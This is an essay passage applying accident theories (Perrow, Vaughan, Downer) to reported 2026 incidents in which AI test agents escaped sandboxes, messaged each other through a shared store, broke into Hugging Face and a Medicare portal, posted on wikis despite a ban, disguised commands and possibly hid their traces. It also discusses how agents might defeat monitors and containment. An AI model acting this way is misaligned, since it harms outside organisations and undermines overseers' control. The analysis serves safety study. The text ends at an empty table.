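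Their first reason for optimism about accidents is that AI takes time to adopt. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products on it and adopting those products. A language model, for example, is a method, and a code editor based on it is a product. Adoption comes last and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and banks have regulators, old equipment and staff to retrain. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI in such places lags decades behind what the methods can do. If they are right, a hospital will discover most of a system's faults in a small trial, long before a country depends on it.

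They also give the companies that build and deploy AI the main responsibility for preventing accidents. Customers put pressure on these companies by avoiding unsafe products, and regulation can add to that pressure where it is too weak. The companies can use controls already common in computer security, including audits, monitoring, fail-safes and least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that books meeting rooms should not have access to payroll records.

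*AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover, for the failures that still get through. A bank is more resilient, for example, if it has practised restoring its records. Weick and his colleagues similarly found that reliable organisations practise recovering from surprises.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply by the Substack writer oliviahelens, begins with the suspicion that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may well be so, but it isn't evidence against the essay's argument. The order in which developers do things is a bigger problem for that argument.

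Slow deployment, like a licence to release a model, does nothing about accidents in testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. To find out whether a model can break into computers, testers have to give it tools and let it try, so it may be at its most dangerous before any customer has it. Even a thirty-year delay in hospitals and banks adopting such agents would have made no difference in July 2026. Developers' own staff also use each new model before any outside organisation adopts it.

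Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a test is an ordinary hazardous activity, like an experiment in a chemical laboratory, and that ordinary security covers it. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* supports this view, although the company sells security services and has an interest in problems that such services can solve. Least privilege and monitoring are useful inside a laboratory. But this answer no longer relies on time for protection and instead depends on developers following the rules. Market pressure is a poor way to make them do so, because the victim of an escaped test may not be a customer who can stop buying from the developer. Victims can sue, but only if they learn who harmed them.

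Resilience works much better against accidents during testing, because it protects the victim whether or not the developer was careful. IST notes that Hugging Face detected and contained the intruder on its own. But Hugging Face is a technology company with people who understand AI agents, while a small hospital or rural water utility may have nobody watching its network at night.

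## Accidents that competent organisations have anyway

The eight practices protect an organisation against foreseeable dangers. Three sociologists have given different reasons why even a well-run organisation may fail to foresee some dangers. Charles Perrow thought that some systems are too complex for anyone to predict how they will fail. Diane Vaughan found that an organisation can drift into danger while following its own procedures. John Downer argues that engineers can reason well from the best evidence they have and still rely on a false belief.

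### Perrow's theory and Three Mile Island

Perrow began with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, recalls writing a position paper on it and deciding that the cause lay in how the plant was put together. His book *Normal Accidents* followed in 1984. The argument has four steps:

1. Anything in a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies.
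2. In some systems, small failures can combine in ways that no designer expected and no operator can make sense of at the time. Perrow called this interactive complexity.
3. In some systems, one failure leads to the next so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in. He called this tight coupling.
4. A system with both properties will therefore have a serious accident sooner or later, however hard its staff try to prevent one.

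An accident that happens in this way is called a "normal accident". "Normal" here means inevitable, not frequent. Perrow wrote, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," in a passage collected in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022).

Complexity and coupling are separate properties. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex, because a fault in the first can upset the second. A university is complex too, but loosely coupled. If a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class or the students can wait a week. A dam is simple but tightly coupled, since everyone understands what has gone wrong when it bursts and nobody can do anything about it. Perrow placed industries on a chart with these two axes:

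| | Simple (he said "linear") | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | Dams, power grids, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loosely coupled** | Post offices, most factories | Universities, research firms |

Three Mile Island was his main example. Downer (2010) retells the accident in *Anatomy of a Disaster*. On 28 March 1979, moisture from a blocked water filter tripped valves that controlled the flow of cold water into the plant's cooling system. The backup supply did not flow either, because someone had left its valves closed. A light in the control room indicated this, but a tag hanging from a switch covered it. As the reactor heated up, a relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open. The control panel showed the valve as closed, because the panel's light depended on the signal sent to the valve, not on the valve's actual position.

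At Three Mile Island, cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Steam bubbles in the reactor pushed water up into the tank that the operators used to gauge the water level, so the reactor seemed too full when it was running dry. They cut back the emergency water, as they had been trained to do. About two hours in, someone who had just arrived worked out what was wrong. By the end, over half of the core had melted. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) counts four failures, three of which had happened before, and says that the staff could easily have handled any one of them on its own.

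Some arithmetic shows why he thought inspectors could not prevent such accidents. A plant with 1,000 parts has about 41 billion possible combinations of four parts. If each combination had a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing together and causing a disaster in a given year, the plant would have about a 4% chance of such an accident every year. No inspector could examine 41 billion combinations, and the one that was going to fail would look no different from the rest beforehand.

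But the same combination of failures had occurred before Three Mile Island. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered little damage. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. A letter would have cost almost nothing, so the accident meets the preventability test. American utilities later founded an industry body that circulates such warnings.

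Perrow conceded that people at the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He claimed that an accident would have happened eventually even if they had. That may be true, but this accident is poor evidence for it because the company apparently made so little effort.

### Perrow's verdict on Chernobyl

Readers often take Chernobyl as proof of Perrow's theory. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) says that Chernobyl and the other disasters of the 1980s perfectly confirmed his warnings, and *Normal Accidents and Macro-Systems* cites Chernobyl as an example of a normal accident.

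Perrow disagreed. In *Accidents, Normal*, he writes that Chernobyl, the Challenger explosion, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India were not truly system accidents, his other name for normal accidents. He says designers, managers and workers made large mistakes, and calls all four accidents "clearly avoidable". He refers readers to the afterword of his book's 1999 edition for details. In 2012 he repeated the judgement on Chernobyl, adding that complexity and tight coupling had contributed to the accident but had not caused it.

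On Perrow's reading, Chernobyl supports the view that competence would have been enough to prevent the accident. This agrees with the investigators' 1992 findings. Chernobyl is therefore the wrong example for anyone arguing that AI will have a similar disaster because complex technology always fails.

Perrow's handling of Fukushima reveals a weakness in his theory of "normal" accidents. *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (Perrow, 2011) used the disaster as an example of the unpredictable cascades that such accidents produce. A year later the plant's owner admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, and Perrow stopped calling the accident normal. The evidence justified that change, but if any serious management failure disqualifies an accident, very few will ever count as normal, because a thorough investigation nearly always finds one. The theory could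 therefore be true but explain hardly any of the disasters people remember. Perrow also complained that investigators blame whatever conditions they find and never look at plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

Downer accepts that normal accidents are a small class but defends the theory. Andrew Hopkins, a critic he cites, objected that it offers little help with prevention. Downer answers that it forces people to admit that some accidents can be prevented only by not building the system. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, which takes an engineering approach to safety, agrees with Perrow about the difficulties but calls him "unnecessarily pessimistic" about dealing with them.

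Perrow's own remedy was to redesign dangerous systems as separate modules, so that a failure in one cannot spread to the others. Computer engineers already do this routinely. Competent organisations can therefore prevent even some normal accidents, if they start with the system's design rather than its operation.

### Where AI agents belong on the chart

AI agents meet most of Perrow's criteria for complexity. Many copies run on one model and share its flaws. One agent's output becomes another's input, which creates feedback loops. Staff monitor the agents indirectly, through logs, and nobody fully understands the underlying model.

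Coupling depends much more on how people use the agents. Perrow classed research firms with universities as loosely coupled, and an AI developer whose agents only write drafts for staff to read belongs there too. An agent that makes a thousand changes a minute to a bank's payment records is about as tightly coupled as a reactor. A company can loosen the coupling by requiring approval for large changes, limiting how fast the agent works and keeping copies of the records. Each measure sacrifices some of the speed that made the agent attractive, so competition pushes companies towards tight coupling.

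The millennium bug is a partly reassuring precedent. Many computers stored the year as two digits, and people feared they would fail together when 1999 turned into 2000. Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, called the bug the "quintessential" normal accident of the time. Many systems failed, including cash machines and some power plants, but the failures stayed separate. Perrow wrote afterwards that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. But programmers had also spent years repairing the fault before a date everyone knew, and nobody knows when a flaw in a widely used AI model will show up.

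An accident also needs bad luck to become a disaster. After the Bhopal gas leak, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the country over twenty years that could have been as deadly. None was, for reasons such as favourable wind or few people living nearby. To cause a disaster, an escaped AI agent would similarly have to reach a system that millions of people depend on and that nobody can quickly restore. Near misses may therefore far outnumber disasters even where the danger is real.

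### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared Perrow's theory with the more optimistic one behind high-reliability research. He studied the American nuclear weapons forces, which seemed to support the optimistic theory because they had plenty of money, strict discipline and several layers of safeguards, and had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. Sagan searched the records for near misses and asked which theory explained them better.

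He found many. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. It had been circling there as an extra safeguard against false alarms, so that its crew could confirm whether the Soviet Union had attacked the station. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with the bomber and the station at once, as they would have in a real attack, and the safeguard could have caused a false alarm.

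*Normal Accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* describes a similar case. In June 1980, screens at several American command posts showed incoming missiles because of a fault in a safety check. To confirm that its lines were working, the warning centre continuously sent out a test message in the same format as a real warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. A faulty 46-cent chip changed zeros in the message to twos. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers recognised the alarm as false within minutes because neither satellites nor radar had detected anything.

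Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. *Accidents, Normal* reports that he also found poor training and a failure to learn from accidents, because groups within the forces put their own interests ahead of safety. Perrow wrote that entry, so he was summarising a conclusion that favoured his own theory. Defenders of high reliability can reply that none of the near misses over decades of operation led to a nuclear explosion, let alone a war.

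Both are right, because the forces avoided the disaster but were less careful than their record suggested. AI developers have more to learn from the second point. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents it watches may share their blind spots, and it may need access to everything they can reach. Before adding a safeguard, developers should therefore ask what would happen if it failed.

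### How small departures come to look safe

The space shuttle's booster seals had been getting damaged for more than four years before they failed on Challenger in 1986. The seals were rubber rings that kept hot gas inside the booster rockets, and by design the gas was not supposed to reach them at all. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten into one. They judged the damage acceptable because they calculated that a ring could lose much more rubber and still seal, and because there was a second ring behind it. When later flights came back with worse damage, they repeated the analysis and raised the amount they would accept. In 1985 NASA formally listed the seals as a reason not to launch, then waived the restriction before each flight.

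Diane Vaughan studied these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that the managers had mostly followed the rules. They held the required reviews, documented the damage and justified each launch. She called the process the "normalization of deviance", meaning that people gradually accept a warning sign because nothing bad followed the last time. The argument goes like this:

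1. Any real system departs from its design in small ways, and staff have to decide which departures matter.
2. They judge a new departure against the ones they have already accepted.
3. Each success makes the latest departure seem safer and becomes the standard for the next.
4. An organisation can therefore move far from its original standard without anyone taking a step that looks reckless.

The third step is bad statistics. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The 24 successful flights before it ruled out only a risk of loss above about 12% per flight, so the record was consistent with losing one shuttle in every nine launches.

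The engineers also had better evidence than they used. On the night before the launch, they compared only the flights that had damaged seals in the main joints. One of those had launched in warm weather, so temperature seemed not to matter. Of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters were recovered, all four that launched with the joints colder than 18 °C had damaged seals, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 250.

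Perrow thought Vaughan was too lenient on the managers. He writes that engineers pounded tables the night before the launch and were overruled, which he saw as an exercise of power rather than a habit, and he argues that "we miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power." The disagreement affects the remedy. NASA needed outsiders to compare each flight with the original design if the trouble was habit, but someone the managers could not overrule if it was power. The evidence supports both explanations, since habit accounts for the four years before that night and power for the decision to overrule the engineers.

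NASA relapsed into drift, although both remedies are on the list of eight practices and competence might therefore be expected to prevent it. In 2003, seven years after Vaughan's book was published, the shuttle Columbia broke up because a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing at launch. Foam had been coming loose for years, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem.

Drift can also happen between organisations. In April 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather, killing 26 people. Scott Snook, an army officer who studied the case, found that the crews of the jets, the helicopters and the radar plane directing them had each adapted the written procedures to suit their own work, which he called "practical drift". No single change was serious, and daily operations had gone safely for more than three years.

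An AI developer could drift in the same way. Suppose an agent in a test tries to reach the internet and the firewall stops it. Staff record the attempt as harmless because nothing got out. By the thirtieth attempt, they call it known behaviour and turn off the alert. Meanwhile, the company that runs the servers loosens a firewall rule because it has heard no complaints. Each decision would pass a review on its own, and only a review of both companies could catch the problem.

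### Reasonable beliefs that turn out false

On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands when a strip of its fuselage about 18 feet long tore away. A flight attendant was swept out and died. The pilots landed the plane with everyone else still on board.

Downer examines why the damage surprised Boeing. Its engineers had expected cracks, so they divided the metal skin into panels ten inches square, edged with straps meant to stop a tear from spreading. The design allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches. They pressurised and depressurised a section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number they expected in a plane's working life, and no major crack appeared. They also drove blades into a pressurised fuselage, and the skin tore as they had predicted. But the test section was new, dry and well glued, while the Aloha plane was 19 years old, had flown in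 salty air and had poorly bonded joints. Tiny cracks beside a row of rivets joined into one long crack that the straps could not stop.

Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one that happens because a technical belief turns out to be false even though people had good reason to hold it. He argues that engineers have to rely on theories and tests, and that a test is always simpler than the world, so someone must decide what to leave out. Even a sensible decision can be wrong, so some sensible decisions will lead to accidents.

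Downer's example is open to dispute. American investigators blamed the airline's maintenance, and engineers already knew that early 737s had faulty joints that led to cracks. Downer grants that others may read the case differently and says his argument doesn't depend on this example. He also admits that companies could use the idea to escape blame, and that most accidents are probably not of this kind.

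Epistemic accidents differ from normal ones in ways that matter for AI. They are most likely in new technology, whether or not it is complex. They also tend to recur, because every copy of the design relies on the same false belief. Two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months in 1954 because stress had concentrated at the corners of their square windows. Investigators also learn from epistemic accidents, and the Comet crashes led aircraft designers to give up square windows.

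Downer's *Rational Accidents* argues that, given the limits of tests and models, it should be impossible to make airliners as reliable as they are today. His 2010 paper suggests that manufacturers manage it by changing their designs slowly and learning from decades of crashes. For example, they were slow to replace aluminium with lighter materials because what they knew about how aluminium cracks would no longer have applied.

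AI developers release new models every few months, and a lesson from one model's accident may not apply to the next. An airline's methods would therefore help a developer less than they help an airline, even if the developer copied them perfectly.

### A theory, a rulebook and a fence

In January 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AI development doesn't meet even Chernobyl's standard. The reactor's operators had a theory of how it worked and a rulebook, which they violated. AI developers have no comparable theory of their models, so nobody can write down the limits within which a model is safe, and discipline is of little use without them.

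The comparison overstates the quality of Chernobyl's rulebook, which had gaps and which the operators partly misunderstood. The theory that could have saved them was known in the research institutes but not in the control room. Still, physicists could work out from the 1983 measurements that lowering the rods might raise the power. Yudkowsky is right on the central point that no institute could do the equivalent for an AI model by calculating which instruction would make it dangerous.

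In a 2023 survey of catastrophic AI risks, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside argued that accidents are unavoidable, and that organisations should concentrate on keeping them from growing into catastrophes. They wrote that nuclear accidents happen even though engineers understand reactors well, and that AI is far less well understood. They recommended the habits of high-reliability organisations but warned that these would not be enough.

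Basic competence could have prevented one of their examples, though. While tidying up code, OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used to train a model, and overnight it learned to produce sexually explicit text. Someone could have caught the mistake without any theory of neural networks by reading a few samples after the first hour.

People can also contain things they do not understand. The containment building at Three Mile Island worked even though the operators misread the state of their reactor for hours. Laboratories handle viruses before anyone knows how dangerous they are. The staff do need to understand the container. A computer with no outside connection is a good container for an AI agent, whatever the agent would do if it could get out.

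Unlike a reactor, a capable agent may search for the weakest part of its containment, and extra layers protect less against an agent that does. Suppose containment has three independent layers, and a random fault has a one in a hundred chance of getting through each. One fault in a million gets through all three. An agent that can keep trying each layer until it succeeds, then move on to the next, needs about 300 attempts on average rather than a million.

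Alarms restore much of the protection. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of raising an alarm, and someone stops the agent at the first alarm, the chance that it gets through all three layers unnoticed is about one in 1,300. If the chance of an alarm is only 2%, the chance of getting through rises to about one in 26. Monitoring therefore matters more against an agent that searches than against a passive hazard, and competent organisations already do it.

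The calculation assumes that the agent does not learn to avoid the alarms. *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Maggetti, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems schemed or falsely appeared to share their developers' aims. An agent that behaves well only when it detects a test would defeat both the test and the alarm. Nobody has a reliable way to rule this out in a highly capable model, so under the preventability test this is a gap in scientific knowledge, not in management.

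Containment also protects people only while the agent stays contained, and developers earn money by letting agents use real mailboxes, databases and bank accounts. When they do, they rely less on containment and more on their beliefs about the model, so gaps in their knowledge of the model do the most harm in these deployments.

### What competence can reach

AI accidents fall into three groups, according to how much basic institutional competence can do about them:

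| What competence does | Kind of accident | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents it | Someone knew of the fault, or an ordinary check would have found it | An agent escapes with a password that staff left in its test environment |
| Makes it rarer or smaller | Several small faults combine, or standards slip gradually | Agents at two banks react to each other's errors, and a limit on transactions stops them after an hour |
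| Cannot reach it | Everyone had good reason to trust the model or the safeguard, and the first failure is severe | An agent passes every known test, gets access to a payment system and then corrupts it |

Which group an accident belongs to depends on what people knew at the time. Even if the Aloha accident belonged to the third group, a repeat would not, because inspectors afterwards knew what to look for. A small accident can move a class of larger ones into the first group if the developer reports it and others act on the report.

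The only way to prevent accidents in the third group is not to run the system. Perrow recommended this for technologies with enough potential for catastrophe. But if it counted as an ordinary safety practice, every accident would be preventable and the preventability test would be meaningless. The test should count postponing a particular experiment or release, which hazardous industries do routinely, but not abandoning the technology, which is a decision for governments and voters.

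The first group is probably the largest for now. Perrow thought that preventable failures vastly outnumber normal accidents, and Downer makes a similar concession about epistemic ones. But the proportions would change as developers improved. Suppose that good practice would prevent nine out of ten AI accidents, and that every developer adopted it tomorrow. The accident rate would fall to a tenth of its current level. If the underlying danger then doubled every year, the rate would return to its old level in about three years and four months, and good practice would not prevent any of the remaining accidents.

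## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about the developers' competence

In 2026, agents belonging to several leading AI developers entered computers without permission. No essential service stopped, and none of these incidents was an AI Chernobyl. But they left dated records, so we can apply the preventability test to each one by asking whether a known and affordable measure would have stopped it.

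### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented of these incidents. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did. The three were outside researchers, two from METR, which measures what AI models can do, and one from the safety group Redwood Research.

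OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an environment with no direct internet access. But all the agents fetched the software they needed from one shared store on OpenAI's network. They discovered that they could leave each other notes there, and that flaws in the store gave them a way out of their sandboxes. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

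Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because exploiting the flaw they were assigned could not produce the result the test required. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The two investigations differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them as looking for answers to copy. Wijk and colleagues, who had about 1,300 transcripts, think most were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already calculate the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check their method too. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never built such a check.

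The agents ran commands on 41 of the units that process Hugging Face's datasets, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models. The agents also broke into an application run by another company's customer and attacked OpenAI itself. When OpenAI's staff finally cleaned up, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

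### Warnings from May to July

The agents had been misbehaving for two months by then. On 12 May one of them left a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May agents used the store to reach the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw some of the forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. The staff who responded traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store as a message board and a route into other systems. The people on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

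Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the store. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders shut it down, closed the security holes they knew about, and told the manufacturer. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also describes gaps in monitoring and governance.

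OpenAI could not have fixed every flaw in the store, because nobody had known about some of them. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the accident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend, and nobody can yet do this reliably. But the preventability test requires only one measure that would have worked, so the accident would fail it only if flawless software or a perfectly aligned model had been the only remedy.

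The surest measure was to keep the agents away from the shared store. OpenAI did this on 20 July, when it blocked their access, and it later removed the store from that part of its network. It could have done the same on 5 July, though staff would have had to install the agents' software in advance and the tests would have started late. Closing the known holes was easier, but the agents found another way out in about a day.

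Another measure was to monitor the agents' chain of thought, the text in which they reason before they act. A second model can scan this text for signs of trouble. OpenAI already did this, but mostly for agents that wrote code for its staff, not for agents in research tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

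That claim deserves some caution, because OpenAI already knew what to look for. The accounts also differ on whether agents could fool a monitor. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some commands, though only on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors read. An alarm also helps only if the person who receives it stops the test, and the people on call in June had decided not to.

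The decision of 27 June is the easiest to criticise but also the hardest to judge fairly, because security staff get many alarms and would get little done if they stopped work for each one. Stopping that day would also have achieved little unless OpenAI had then cut off the store. The decision to resume on 7 July is much harder to defend. Agents taking control of a company's own server can't have been routine, and a longer pause would have delayed testing by a few days.

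Responders identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents either did not know about it or did not grasp its significance. Similarly, Soviet engineers measured the control rod fault in 1983, but the operators who needed to know never heard about it.

In April, it may have been reasonable to believe that agents in separate sandboxes would not cooperate. If the agents had broken out then, the incident might have counted as one of Downer's epistemic accidents. But by July, OpenAI's own records contradicted that belief, so the break-in was fairly clearly preventable.

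### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through a monitoring system that uses language models to pick out suspicious signals. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the first hostile action to 9 July and the last to the afternoon of 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face told the public and the police on 16 July, without knowing whose agents had carried out the intrusion.

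Hugging Face's defences were good but not perfect. The attackers spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company later changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day. When its staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender's requests from an attacker's, so the staff used an open-weight model on their own machines instead.

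On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later an alarm at OpenAI warned of agents attacking its own network, but at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. They learned that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

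OpenAI took nine days from the first theft of Hugging Face's credentials to realise that its agents might be responsible. It might have taken far longer if agents had not also attacked OpenAI. It informed Hugging Face the same day it realised this, and the public the next day.

Nearly everything that outsiders know about the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at that week. OpenAI's response was outside the scope of their investigation. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their wording.

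OpenAI's account, like the first official account of Chernobyl, comes from people with a stake in the outcome. It is more believable in one respect, because its admissions about May and June embarrass the company. Its statement about what senior leaders did not know suits the company better, and nobody independent has checked it. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine the root causes of such incidents in future, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address those causes.

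### The Medicare portal

The most serious delay in telling a victim happened in Australia. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), an agent that OpenAI was using to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a website that publishes Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public files.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released on 23 November:

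- OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, during a search of old test and training runs. That was 54 days after it happened.
- OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, another 29 days later. It wrote to an address where members of the public can report security problems.
- The agency's staff first looked at the email about 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox.
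- The Prime Minister's office and the country's cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after OpenAI had sent the email.

Australians learned of the break-in from their prime minister in late September, about fourteen weeks after it happened. The harm was small. The agent read parts of the site's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

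Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also said nobody called a minister because staff saw the matter as "a technical situation" and looked for technical contacts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

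This agent needed the web for its research, so OpenAI could not have sealed it off completely. OpenAI could have restricted it to approved websites, or watched it live and stopped it when it began probing for weaknesses. Both are ordinary measures, and either would probably have worked, though the approved websites might well have included a government statistics page.

The delay is even easier to judge because OpenAI has since been much faster. When an OpenAI agent got into a New South Wales government system, the company told the state within 48 hours, compared with 83 days in the Medicare case. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors training in real time, and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. These improvements needed no scientific discovery. But the alarm did not prevent the second break-in, so it is evidence only that good practice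 shortens such incidents.

Services Australia made ordinary mistakes too. Its website had a flaw that let anyone give the server instructions without a password, and Kwon described the break-in as "not super-sophisticated". A human intruder could have broken in the same way and, unlike the AI, would not have sent an email afterwards.

### What outsiders found on other websites

Between May and July, OpenAI's agents also left notes for each other on old wikis and abandoned websites. OpenAI had let the agents read the web but forbidden them to post on it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed*, which relays a Reuters investigation. Outside researchers found between 18 and 23 affected sites, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008.

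The worst affected site was a small German wiki. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) reports that agents made 15,000 to 18,000 edits over three months, or 160 to 200 a day, while the site's moderator tried to remove them. The ban on posting seems to have been only an instruction to the agents. A program that counted how often they contacted each site could have raised an alarm within days. Stopping every post would have been harder, since the agents found unusual ways to write to websites. Simple monitoring would therefore have kept the problem small but not eliminated it.

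OpenAI did not make the wiki case public. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress had written to ask whether there were other incidents like it, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer. No American law required disclosure, according to Fortune (2026). The European Commission had received a report on the wiki but would not say when. European rules give developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most serious. OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in for about twice the 15-day limit before it wrote to Australia, where the European rules do not apply.

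On 1 October Asymmetric Security, a firm that investigates computer break-ins, published a longer list. It found that OpenAI's agents had taken data from 55 websites, including those of the FBI and the Mayo Clinic, between March and 20 September (Smalley, 2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*). Most of the data was public. But the agents had also looked for exposed configuration files and created accounts, and some records of their activity had disappeared.

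The firm could not tell whether the agents meant to hide their tracks or were working around the limits of a test, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*. OpenAI replied that most of the activity involved "routine research tasks", and the SEC, the American financial regulator, said that no private information had been accessed on its site. These cases are mild, and some may have been no worse than aggressive copying of public pages.

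The way outsiders found these incidents shows more about the developers' competence than the harm does. Asymmetric had begun its investigation only days earlier. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* describes how another group, the research lab Transluce, discovered activity going back to 6 March by examining requests that agents had sent through a public web-scanning service. Some of the evidence had been available to anyone for months, and OpenAI had better evidence in its own logs. Fortune (2026) remarks that concern about oversight is likely to grow when outside researchers, rather than the companies, reveal the full scale of such incidents.

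By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world. Its review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. If OpenAI can afford this review, it could also have afforded to monitor the agents as they worked.

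### Other developers and their testers

OpenAI and Anthropic both had agents get out. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) also reports that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. Checking that a test environment is sealed before starting the test is one of the most basic precautions, so these breaches were preventable.

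Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face break-in and found no breach of an Australian government site. A search of that size is good practice, but the breaches in other countries had begun about three months before the disclosure.

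Developers also hire outside firms to test their models. Incidents involving Meta's and Google's models occurred at one of these firms, Irregular. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has also mentioned an incident involving Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face break-in. A faulty test environment at a shared contractor can affect several developers at once, even if each is careful on its own premises. To prevent this, a developer can inspect the contractor's set-up before handing over a model, as an airline inspects the workshop that repairs its engines.

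The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides a rare count of how often agents misbehave. In one of its tests, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 4% to 14%. Such actions vary in seriousness, and the rate would differ in other tests. But even a 1% rate would mean hundreds of misbehaving agents in a test with tens of thousands.

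### The incidents compared

The detection times below run from the start of an incident until the developer, or the outsider named, noticed it. The disclosure times run from detection until the victim or the public heard about the incident.

| Incident | Missing practice | Preventable? | Time to detection | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
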